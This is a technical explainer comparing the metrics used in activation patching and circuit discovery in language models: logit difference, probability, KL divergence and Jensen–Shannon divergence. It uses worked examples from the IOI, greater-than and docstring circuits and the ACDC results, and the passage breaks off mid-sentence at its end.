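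Milder damage is harder to spot. If a patch shrinks all the logits by 10%, the logit difference goes from −3 to −2.7, which counts as 5% of full recovery. Checking the probability of "Mary" doesn't reliably reveal the damage, because that probability might rise or fall depending on how likely the other tokens were.

Some neurons in language models do something close to this in normal operation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer of models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. These neurons write mainly in directions that have almost no direct effect on any logit. But they increase the residual stream's norm, so the final layer norm divides by a larger s. This scales down the logits and makes the model less confident without much changing its top answer. Direct logit attribution misses almost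 all of this effect, because v · c(i) is close to zero.

The logit difference controls for a head that favours names in general, because adding the same amount to both names' logits leaves their difference unchanged. Multiplying both logits by the same factor scales the difference, so the metric doesn't control for neurons that adjust the model's overall confidence, such as entropy neurons. Patching one of these could bring a corrupted run's logit difference closer to zero without adding any information about who received the book.

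*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, recommends also patching states that should be irrelevant to the task, as a comparison. If these patches produce similar scores, the original effect probably reflects general disturbance. Zhao also advises changing as little as possible between the clean and corrupted prompts, because otherwise a patch may restore the metric for an accidental reason. Neither precaution rules out a false positive for a particular component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this risk but don't measure how often it occurs, so its practical importance is unknown.

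Noising is less vulnerable to this problem. The run starts with a logit difference of +3, so a patch that flattens the output lowers the logit difference, the probability and the accuracy together. The component then looks important, and in a sense it is, but perhaps for language modelling in general rather than for this task.

### Which answer moved?

Even when the model still works, a rise of 2 in the logit difference may mean that the right answer's logit rose by 2, that the wrong answer's logit fell by 2, or some mixture. These changes may involve different mechanisms. For example, a name mover head that copies "Mary" and a head that suppresses "John" could have identical scores.

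Some researchers now report the log-probability of each answer as well as the logit difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for activation patching across all 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 160 pairs of prompts that led the model to choose a short-term or a long-term option.

But log-probabilities can fail to separate the two causes. Take a corrupted run with logits of 0 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 0 for "the". A patch that raises the "Mary" logit by 2 increases the log-probability of "Mary" by 1.75. A patch that lowers the "John" logit by 2 increases it by 1.54, because "John" had most of the probability and some of it moves to "Mary". A reader could easily conclude from these figures that both patches raised the "Mary" logit.

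The individual logits separate the cases better, provided the researcher first subtracts the mean logit to remove the arbitrary baseline. With a vocabulary of 50,257, changing one logit by 2 shifts the mean by only 0.00004, so the first patch would raise "Mary" by 2 and leave "John" unchanged, while the second would leave "Mary" unchanged and lower "John" by 2. A centred logit can still rise because a component boosts many words at once, so it supplements the logit difference rather than replacing it.

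Some researchers want a metric that also counts a drop in a wrong answer's logit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used four-option questions and measured the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four. The study argues that measuring only the correct option's logit would miss components that help by lowering the others.

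### Compared with what?

Logit difference compares only two tokens, the answer and one alternative, so the measured effect depends on which alternative is chosen. The head that boosts all names has an effect of 0 when the alternative is "John" and 1 when it is "the". In IOI the corrupted prompt supplies an obvious alternative, but many tasks have several plausible wrong answers or several ways of writing the same answer.

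One response is to average logits over several tokens. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model chooses one of ten confidence levels, and the metric is the logit of its original choice minus the mean logit of the other nine. Ahmad and colleagues average over up to five spellings each of "true" and "false", which differ in capitalisation and leading space. They keep only spellings that a model's tokenizer treats as a single token. Using means rather than sums keeps the scale comparable between models with different numbers of usable spellings.

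Averaging over the alternatives makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary token, but it can hide a change that matters. Suppose the logit of the model's chosen confidence level is 2 above that of the closest alternative, and a patch raises that alternative by 3. The alternative now ranks first, but the mean of the nine alternatives has risen by only 0.33, so the averaged score barely changes. A researcher can catch this by also computing the difference against the strongest alternative. The description of the experiment should always state which alternatives were used, because that choice determines which components can show an effect.

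Logit difference depends only on the logits of the two tokens it compares, whichever alternative is chosen. In the three-token example, the logits are 2 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "the". If a patch adds 10 to the logit for "the", the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays at 2. But the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.47 to about 0.00005, and the model now almost always outputs "the".

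Real tasks can have a similar problem. According to *Beyond Patching*, logits can mislead when neighbouring vocabulary entries absorb a disproportionate share of the probability. The simplest check is to report the combined probability of the two answers alongside their logit difference. In the example, the combined probability falls from 0.53 to about 0.00005, which shows that the patch has stopped the model from doing the task.

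This check shows that the two answers have lost probability but not which tokens gained it, and it misses changes among the remaining tokens if their total stays the same. That may be acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names. It is a more serious problem for a claim that a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, especially since, as *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

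## What does KL divergence add, and what does it cost?

KL divergence measures changes that logit difference leaves out. In the earlier three-token example, adding 10 to the logit of "the" doesn't affect the logit difference between the names, but the KL divergence relative to the clean run rises to 4.6.

Conmy and colleagues make the main case for KL divergence as a metric for circuit searches, which is that it needs no answer labels. It therefore applies to any next-token prediction, including tasks where nobody could list the right answers. *MechRL* (2026), for example, uses a rescaled KL divergence to train a single pruning policy on twelve different behaviours of GPT-2 small.

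KL divergence also penalizes deviations from the full model in either direction. A circuit that gives "Mary" a higher probability than the model does scores worse than one that matches the model. The score reaches its best value, zero, only when the circuit reproduces the model's distribution, including its mistakes. Logit difference can keep rising past the model's own value, so a search that maximizes it can produce a circuit that does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain.

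### How ACDC finds a circuit

ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each edge carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. The researcher supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold τ, and the algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations.
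2. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
3. Pick one edge that enters the node and remove it temporarily, by giving the receiving component the corrupted value along that edge.
4. Run the reduced graph on the clean prompts and compute its average KL divergence from the full model.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
6. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node, working back towards the input.

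If G is the full model and H is the current graph, the condition for removing an edge is

KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.22, the edge is removed, because the rise of 0.02 is below τ. If removing the next edge would raise it to 0.30, that edge is kept, because the rise of 0.08 exceeds τ. The threshold limits the rise at each step, not the total rise, so many small rises can add up to a large divergence.

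Conmy and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones. With τ at 0.0575, the search took eight minutes on one GPU and found nine heads, all of which belong to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit.

### Over-optimization

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC with logit difference in place of KL. With this metric, the search removes an edge whenever doing so lowers the logit difference by less than the threshold. It also removes any edge whose removal raises the logit difference, so it discards edges that work against the right answer. Some of the smaller IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, while the full model's was 4.11 on the same prompts. Those circuits favored the correct name over the other by more than 3 million to 1, compared with about 61 to 1 for the full model.

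Conmy and colleagues found that rewarding circuits for matching the model's logit difference, instead of maximizing it, is unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, above and below the reference value of 3.55. When the logit difference is too high, the search discards a helpful edge because removing it brings the value closer to the target, but it would keep the same edge if the value were too low. The final circuit therefore depends on the order in which the search tests the edges.

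They also tried keeping every edge whose removal substantially changes the logit difference in either direction. On IOI, this did even worse than maximizing logit difference. They concluded that KL was "the least flawed" of the metrics they had tried, but said results varied too much between tasks for a general verdict.

### Does KL recover known circuits better?

To compare the metrics, Conmy and colleagues checked which edges each search recovered from circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. At each threshold, they computed the share of the reference circuit's edges that the search found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. They joined the points on the curve pessimistically, so a score slightly below 0.5 may not mean the search did worse than guessing.

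The experiments compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based score. The tasks were IOI, the greater-than task about completing years, and a docstring task in which a four-layer model predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

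| Task | Metric | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

KL made ACDC much better on IOI and greater-than, and hardly changed its score on docstring. But HISP did better with the task's own metric on all three tasks, and SP did so on two. Across the nine comparisons, the task metric gave the better score in five, though never by more than 0.05, while KL's two largest advantages were 0.39 and 0.28. These results support using KL in a search that removes edges one at a time, where each removal can push the circuit's task score further past the full model's. They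 are weaker evidence for KL as a general measure of importance.

Other choices mattered as much as the metric. When Conmy and colleagues replaced removed activations with zeros instead of corrupted values, ACDC's AUC on IOI with KL fell from 0.869 to 0.539. The greater-than circuit reported in their abstract came from a run with probability difference. It had 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. A metric that does poorly overall across thresholds can still work well at one of them.

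The reference circuits are also imperfect, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. On the docstring task, ACDC with KL and τ at 0.095 found a 34-edge circuit that was very similar to the reference but still failed at the task. Its mean logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong parameter name. The 37-edge reference circuit did almost as badly, at −1.6, so the use of KL doesn't fully explain the failure. Both circuits had a KL divergence above 1, far from the zero that would guarantee a match with the full model's output.

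A lower threshold gave a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58 and a KL divergence of 0.33. Searching with logit difference gave a 98-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.32 and a KL divergence of 0.67. These circuits differ too much in size to compare the metrics cleanly.

A later study, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that KL had no consistent advantage over logit difference or probability difference for choosing between finished circuits of equal size. It compared pairs of circuits and counted how often each metric gave the better score to the one that reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. For circuits made by editing known ones, this happened in 3.7% of pairs with KL, 6.1% with logit difference and 5.2% with probability difference. For circuits that ACDC and three other methods had found in pretrained language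 models, the rates were 18.0%, 16.4% and 17.6%. However, the study judged behaviour mostly by whether the circuit gave the same answers as the model, which gives no credit for matching the rest of the distribution.

### Negative components

The negative name movers are the clearest example of something ACDC found with KL but missed with logit difference. When ACDC maximized logit difference, it didn't recover them at any threshold. This is expected, because removing them raises logit difference and the search always accepts improvements. With KL, it recovered them at a threshold of 0.00398, in a circuit of 443 edges. But that circuit also contained many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Some of these may be part of the mechanism, while others may affect only tokens unrelated to the task. The negative heads were absent at 0.0575, the threshold that produced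 the clean nine-head circuit.

This gap matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a circuit can seem to recover all of the model's performance when it contains only half of the helpful components and none of the negative ones. Suppose the helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and the negative ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and no negative components also scores 4.

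KL divergence can miss omitted components whose effects cancel. If these components affect only the logits of "Mary" and "John", the output distribution is the same as the model's and the divergence is zero. KL detects the omission only when the missing components also affect the logits of other tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem unsolved, and they note that because KL is sensitive to any deviation, it also tracks variation that a researcher may not care about.

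### Irrelevant changes and missing signs

Ranking heads by KL divergence can put one that has no bearing on the choice of name well ahead of one that does. The hypothetical head that adds 1 to the logits of both names has no effect on the logit difference, but in the three-token example it produces a divergence of 0.117 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). A head that adds 1 to the logit of "John" alone changes the logit difference by 1, but produces a divergence of only 0.040 nats because "John" was already unlikely.

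A divergence also doesn't show which tokens changed, or in which direction. If "Mary" and "John" start out equally likely, a patch that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and one that subtracts 1 both give a divergence of 0.12. In noising, every KL effect is zero or positive, so a name mover and a negative name mover can have the same colour in a heatmap. KL can detect a negative component, but the researcher needs a signed metric such as logit difference to identify it as negative.

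Denoising produces signed KL effects, but the sign shows only whether patching moved the output closer to the clean distribution. *What Drives Representation Steering?* points out that ordinary KL compares the patched output with only one of the two reference runs, and uses a relative variant that accounts for both.

### Why small effects almost disappear

Near the clean run, KL grows with the square of the change in the logits. To see why, let δ(t) be the amount that a patch adds to the logit of token t. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives

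KL = log Σ P_clean(t) · exp(δ(t)) − Σ P_clean(t) · δ(t).

For small changes, exp(δ) is approximately 1 + δ + δ²/2, and log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. The terms proportional to δ cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ · [Σ P_clean(t) · δ(t)² − (Σ P_clean(t) · δ(t))²].

The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. If only two answers are possible and the patch changes their logit difference by δ, the formula becomes ½ · p(1 − p) · δ², where p is the clean probability of the right answer. Halving the change in logits divides the divergence by about four.

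| Fall in logit difference | KL if the clean probability is 50% | KL if the clean probability is 98.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.00009 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.073 |

In the middle column, the largest change is 20 times the smallest in logits but about 350 times the smallest in KL. A noising heatmap coloured by KL will therefore show a few bright cells and many that seem empty, even if effects on the logits vary gradually. Plotting the square root of the divergence removes most of this distortion.

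The right-hand column shows that KL, like probability, becomes less sensitive near certainty. It also responds more there to a fall in the logit difference than to an equal rise. With a clean probability of 98.2%, lowering the logit difference by 1 gives a divergence of 0.012, while raising it by 1 gives 0.007. So in a confident model, noising a negative component produces a weaker signal than noising a helpful component of the same size.

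This shrinkage affects denoising less, because denoising starts from the corrupted run, where the output is already far from the clean distribution and a small change in the logits changes the divergence roughly in proportion. The slope of the divergence is zero at the clean run, which is a problem for gradient-based estimates computed there.

The squaring also affects ACDC. Suppose two edges are equally important, and removing either lowers the logit difference by 0.1 from even odds. Removing one raises the divergence to 0.00125. Removing both raises it to 0.0050, so the second removal adds three times as much as the first. With a threshold of 0.002, ACDC would discard whichever edge it tested first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected their results on one task, in which a small model had to continue repeated sequences, though they don't trace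 this to the metric.

Now suppose the second edge is negative, so that removing it raises the logit difference by 0.1. Removing it after the first edge brings the output back to the full model's, so the divergence falls to zero and ACDC discards the negative edge. With KL, ACDC therefore keeps a negative component only if the circuit has not already lost too much of the helpful contribution. This may be one reason ACDC found the negative name movers only at a low threshold, where it discards fewer edges.

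Very small divergences are also hard to compute accurately. Programs usually compute them by adding and subtracting much larger numbers, and the rounding errors can be larger than the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, removed edges one at a time from GPT-2 models and checked the KL scores from a standard circuit-discovery library. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. At the default precision, 19% of the scores were wrong for GPT-2 small on IOI, 46% for the same model on greater-than and 59% for GPT-2 medium on IOI. Thousands of the scores were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

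The errors were in scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same after correction. ACDC's thresholds on IOI were thousands of times larger than that, so these errors are unlikely to have changed its circuits much. Half precision is riskier, since only 38% of the 1,000 edges with the highest half-precision scores in GPT-2 medium belonged in the top 1,000. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities.

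### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence isn't symmetric. Conmy et al. and Geng et al. both compute KL(model ‖ circuit), which weights each token by its probability under the full model. It is large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that is plausible under the full model. KL(circuit ‖ model) weights tokens by the circuit's probabilities instead, so it is large when the circuit gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the full model. Plausible tokens that the circuit has dropped add almost nothing to it.

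The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose a model has the IOI logit difference of 4.11 and, for simplicity, that only the two names are possible. One circuit undershoots with a logit difference of 2, and another overshoots with 15.

| Circuit's logit difference | KL(model ‖ circuit) | KL(circuit ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.141 |
| 15 | 0.160 | 0.016 |

The overshooting circuit scores worse than the other circuit when the model's distribution comes first in the KL divergence. If the circuit's distribution comes first, the overshooting circuit looks almost perfect, and its divergence can't exceed 0.0163 nats however confident it becomes. The argument that KL prevents over-optimization therefore depends heavily on putting the model first. Even in that order, the penalty is mild when the model is confident: overshooting by nearly 11 logits gives a divergence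 of only 0.16 nats. For small changes, the two orders give nearly the same value because they have the same quadratic approximation.

Papers don't always use the order of arguments shown in their KL formulas. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) write the divergence with the circuit first, but train their circuits to minimize cross-entropy with the full model's output as the target. That cross-entropy equals KL(model ‖ circuit) plus the entropy of the model's distribution, which is constant during training, so they are in effect minimizing the divergence with the model first.

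### A bounded alternative

KL divergence has no upper limit when the clean run's distribution is the first argument. If a token has a probability of 50% in the clean run and one in a billion in the patched run, that token alone contributes 10 nats. A single such prompt can dominate an average. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.05 and one has 10, the mean is 0.15, three times the typical value.

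In the extreme case, the computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero and the divergence becomes infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) had this problem with Pythia-160M in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and reported logit and probability differences instead.

Mondorf and colleagues consider KL unsuitable for comparing tasks because it is unbounded, and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence as well. This compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P and Q are the distributions and M = (P + Q)/2, then

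JSD = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M).

The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it stays finite because M gives some probability to every token that P or Q does. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.693). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses it on this scale to measure how far a patched run is from a clean run in which the model reasons step by step.

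Mondorf and colleagues divide the Jensen-Shannon divergence by ln 2 and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect circuit scores 1. They studied a model with 58 million parameters that edits strings of symbols. For a string-copying circuit, a KL divergence of 4.18 corresponded to a score of 0.23, and a KL divergence of 0.015 to a score of 0.99. The score is not just a rescaling of KL divergence, since a copying circuit and a repeating circuit with similar KL divergences, 0.69 and 0.74, had scores of 0.83 and 0.73.

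Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, large differences become hard to tell apart. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 4 between two possible answers, one patch lowers it to −4 and another lowers it to −8. KL is 3.9 for the first patch and 7.8 for the second, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. Like KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is quadratic near the clean run, so it also shrinks small effects, and its value there is about a quarter of KL's. It still covers the whole vocabulary, so it also detects the effect of the head that raises both names' logits.

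## When has changing the metric changed which components look important?

Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic comparison of patching metrics in 2023. They patched clean activations into corrupted runs on five tasks, in models ranging from a four-layer transformer to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and scored the same patches with several metrics. Changing the metric changed which token position seemed to matter most for recalling a fact, and which attention heads passed a cut-off for importance. A few of the strongest heads passed under every metric.

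### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues argued, based on changes in probability, that MLPs recall a fact while the model processes the last token of the fact's subject. Zhang and Nanda retested this claim with 145 pairs of prompts, such as one asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower and one asking for the city of the Kinkakuji Temple. The prompts in a pair had equal length and different answers, and Zhang and Nanda used each one first as the clean prompt or the corrupted prompt, then as the other. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, with an average logit difference of 6.85.

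They patched the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, at every token position. Then they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token looks more important.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

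With token replacement, the last subject token is far ahead of the middle tokens under probability but barely ahead under logit difference. With noise, probability still favours the last subject token, which supports Meng and colleagues, but logit difference favours the middle tokens. Probability also favours the last subject token with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

Zhang and Nanda don't explain the gap, but the nonlinear conversion from logits to probability could produce it. Because each prompt played both roles, the corrupted runs with token replacement started from an average logit difference of −6.85. If only two answers were possible, a patch that added 2 to this difference would raise the right answer's probability by 0.7 percentage points, and one that added 4 would raise it by 5.4. An effect twice as large in logits would be about eight times as large in probability. So if patches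 at the last subject token tend to be somewhat stronger, probability will exaggerate how much stronger they are.

The ratios also have a weakness, because their sums include the first three layers. Patching those layers has a large effect because GPT-2's first MLP matters for almost any output. The ratios therefore mix this general effect with the middle-layer recall that Meng and colleagues had in mind.

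Other choices changed the results as much as the metric did. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token, but token replacement did not under either metric. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. Patching a window of layers together also gave a higher peak than patching the layers separately and adding up the effects. With noise and probability, Meng and colleagues' original setting, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

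Even if the logit changes simply added up, probability would inflate the effect of a joint patch, because the larger total reaches a steeper part of the curve relating logits to probability. But the effect of a joint patch usually exceeds the sum of the individual effects by at least 20% across metrics, so the curve can't be the whole explanation. The patched layers probably also interact, for instance by keeping corrupted information from passing between them.

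### Which heads pass the threshold on IOI

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts and patched the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads, so they didn't have to judge heatmaps by eye.

Corrupting the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary" produced almost the same list of heads under all three metrics. They all detected name mover 9.9, negative name mover 10.7, S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and induction head 5.5, which helps the model notice the repeated name. They differed only on the other negative name mover, 11.10, which probability missed.

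The threshold explains this miss. In probability, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a negative head had to score below

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

With the lowest possible score at −0.03, a head had to remove at least 90% of the probability remaining on "Mary" in the corrupted run to count as important. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which means it removed about 73%.

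Under probability, 11.10 still scored well below the average head, and a careful reader of the heatmap might have noticed it. It missed the cut-off because the floor compressed its score and because the helpful heads, which had far more room to raise the probability, widened the standard deviation. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.012, the cut-off would have been −0.021 and 11.10 would have passed. The rule measures how unusual a head is among the 144, so it can miss a head that has a real effect.

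A stronger corruption removes even this small margin. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which left "Mary" with a probability of 0.0005, the probability metric detected neither negative name mover, although logit difference still detected them.

Gaussian noise on the second name left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13. That gave patching more room to lower the probability, and all three metrics detected both negative name movers. But the metrics differed on the helpful heads: logit difference detected six (3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9), probability missed 8.10 and 9.9, and KL divergence missed those two and 3.0.

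With noised embeddings, head 0.10 also counted as negative when measured by probability or KL divergence. Its effect on logit difference was negative too, but too small to count. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had classed it with the duplicate-token heads, which help on clean prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the head itself, because the head reads the noised embedding directly.

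They found a similar disruption later in the network. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. With noise, it was 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the first "John". Comparing metrics under noise therefore partly means comparing how they respond to a malfunctioning model.

### Corrupting different names

In all of the results so far, no metric detected name movers 9.6 and 10.0 when the second name was corrupted, even though both write the answer into the output. Zhang and Nanda detected both by corrupting the first two names instead and leaving the third unchanged.

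| Corruption of the first two names | Metric | Name movers detected | Negative name movers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| Random names | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
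| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

No other heads passed the threshold, so the S-inhibition heads, which every metric had detected before, disappeared from all six lists. Changing which names were corrupted replaced most of the list, whereas changing the metric altered only part of it. Zhang and Nanda think the two corruptions trace different information. Changing the second name alters which of the two names is the answer, while changing the first two alters the names themselves, which the name movers copy.

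KL's failure here is harder to explain than probability's, because KL has no floor in denoising. A patch can push the output arbitrarily far from the clean distribution. Under the detection rule, KL can only have missed the negative heads because their effects were small compared with the spread across all heads. The three strong name movers would have widened that spread, but the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from others, such as effects on tokens unrelated to the names.

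### Docstrings, years and sums

Zhang and Nanda applied the same threshold to two more circuits. For the docstring task, they ran a four-layer model on 200 prompts and corrupted the parameter name that the model should predict. They scored each head at each token position. For the greater-than task, they ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and replaced "45" with "01". The table leaves out negative heads.

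| Task and corruption | Detected by all three metrics | Others under logit difference | Others under probability | Others under KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring, token replacement | 3.0, 3.6 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.5 | none | 2.3 |
| Docstring, Gaussian noise | 3.0, 3.6 | 0.5, 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.3, 3.7 | none | 2.2, 2.3, 3.5 |
| Greater-than, token replacement | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 10.4 | none | 6.9 |
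| Greater-than, Gaussian noise | 7.10, 9.1 | 0.9, 8.10, 10.4 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.11, 8.8 | same five as probability |

Every metric detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 on the docstring task and heads 7.10 and 9.1 on the greater-than task, with either corruption method. The docstring heads usually had the largest effects, and earlier work had already identified them as the heads that copy the parameter name to the output. Any of the metrics would have been enough for a researcher looking only for the most important heads.

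Logit difference gave the longest lists of docstring heads, but a longer list is not necessarily more accurate. Conmy and colleagues describe the docstring circuit that earlier researchers found by hand as heads 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. With token replacement, logit difference detected three of these heads and four outside the circuit, while probability detected two and none outside it. The extra heads may be errors, or the earlier researchers may have missed them. Head 2.3 is a reasonable candidate for an omission because logit difference and KL divergence both detected it with either corruption.

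On greater-than with token replacement, the lists of helpful heads differ only in 6.9, which passes under logit difference and KL, and 10.4, which passes only under logit difference. Earlier studies had already found that the four heads KL detected belong to the circuit, so KL did best here by that standard. Only KL detected a negative head, 10.7, which is one of the two negative name movers from IOI.

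The "logit difference" for this task is unusual, which may matter for 10.4. Zhang and Nanda summed the logits of all the valid years and subtracted the summed logits of the earlier years. After 1745 there are 54 valid endings and 45 earlier ones, so a head that added 1 to the logit of every year would raise the score by 9. After 1775 there are 24 valid endings and 75 earlier ones, so the same head would lower the score by 51. In IOI the subtraction removes a general preference for names, but here it doesn't remove a general preference for years. Using the mean logit of each group would fix this.

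In the greater-than task with noise corruption, head 6.1 appeared helpful under probability and KL divergence but harmful under logit difference. Zhang and Nanda describe the heatmaps as noisy and not localized at all, so this reversal may be due more to the corruption than to the choice of metric.

They also looked at arithmetic in GPT-J, where an earlier study by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had found that the effects of patching MLPs peaked sharply in certain layers. That study scored each patch by relative changes in probability:

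½ · [(P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r) + (P_corrupted(r′) − P_patched(r′)) / P_patched(r′)].

Zhang and Nanda reproduced the sharp peak with this metric and token replacement. They traced it to the first denominator, which is usually tiny because the corrupted run gives the right answer almost no probability. When they used noise instead, the denominator was larger and the peak was much less exaggerated.

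Averaging over prompts makes the distortion worse. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 10% on one prompt and 0.01% on another, and a patch adds one percentage point on both. The fraction in the first term is 0.1 for the 10% prompt and 100 for the 0.01% prompt, so the 0.01% prompt determines almost the entire average.

### Why ACDC missed the negative heads with logit difference

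Two of these findings seem to contradict the ACDC results. Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers with KL and never with logit difference, but Zhang and Nanda found the reverse when they corrupted the first two names. Here are their results for negative heads on both tasks, apart from the noisy greater-than runs.

| Experiment | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
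| IOI, second name replaced | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| IOI, noise on the second name | 10.7, 11.10 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| IOI, all three names replaced | 10.7, 11.10 | none | not reported |
| IOI, first two names replaced or noised | 10.7, 11.10 | none | none |
| Greater-than, year replaced | none | none | 10.7 |

The studies seem to contradict each other because they used logit difference differently. Zhang and Nanda gave every head a signed score and looked for unusual values in both directions. ACDC used logit difference as a quantity to maximize, so it discarded any edge whose removal raised logit difference.

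A negative head therefore stands out on a heatmap of signed scores but is missing from ACDC's circuit. Logit difference measures its effect in both cases. Wang and colleagues also used logit difference when they first found the negative name movers.

Keeping every edge with a large effect in either direction would avoid this problem, but that rule did worse overall on IOI in the ACDC experiments. That result reflects the whole search, because ACDC changes the circuit at every step and an edge's effect depends on which edges it has already removed. Zhang and Nanda instead patched each head into an otherwise unchanged corrupted run.

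Using KL doesn't guarantee that a study will detect the negative heads either. ACDC found them at a low threshold but not at a higher one. Single-head patching found them when the researchers corrupted the second name, but not when they corrupted the first two. Whether a study finds a negative component depends on the metric, the corruption, the threshold and the rule for keeping components.

### Metrics that agree

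The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Weight Patching*, which studied how Llama-3.1-8B follows an instruction to write in capital letters. For activation patching, the researchers copied activations from an instruction-tuned model into the corresponding base model while both processed the same prompt. They then compared two metrics. One was KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The other used only an internal state, measuring how closely it matched a direction that the researchers had obtained by averaging the difference between prompts with and without the instruction.

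The two heatmaps were nearly identical, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons overlapped heavily. Because the two metrics have so little in common, this is good evidence that the choice of metric need not matter much. But the comparison covers only one task and includes neither probability nor logit difference. The instruction also changes the likely form of almost every word, so KL's sensitivity to the whole vocabulary may be an advantage here, whereas in IOI it brings in tokens unrelated to the choice of name.

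*What Drives Representation Steering?* comes closer to the comparison that researchers usually face. The steering study treated a run with a refusal-related steering vector as clean and an ordinary run as corrupted. It scored edges in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with logit difference and with a directional form of KL:

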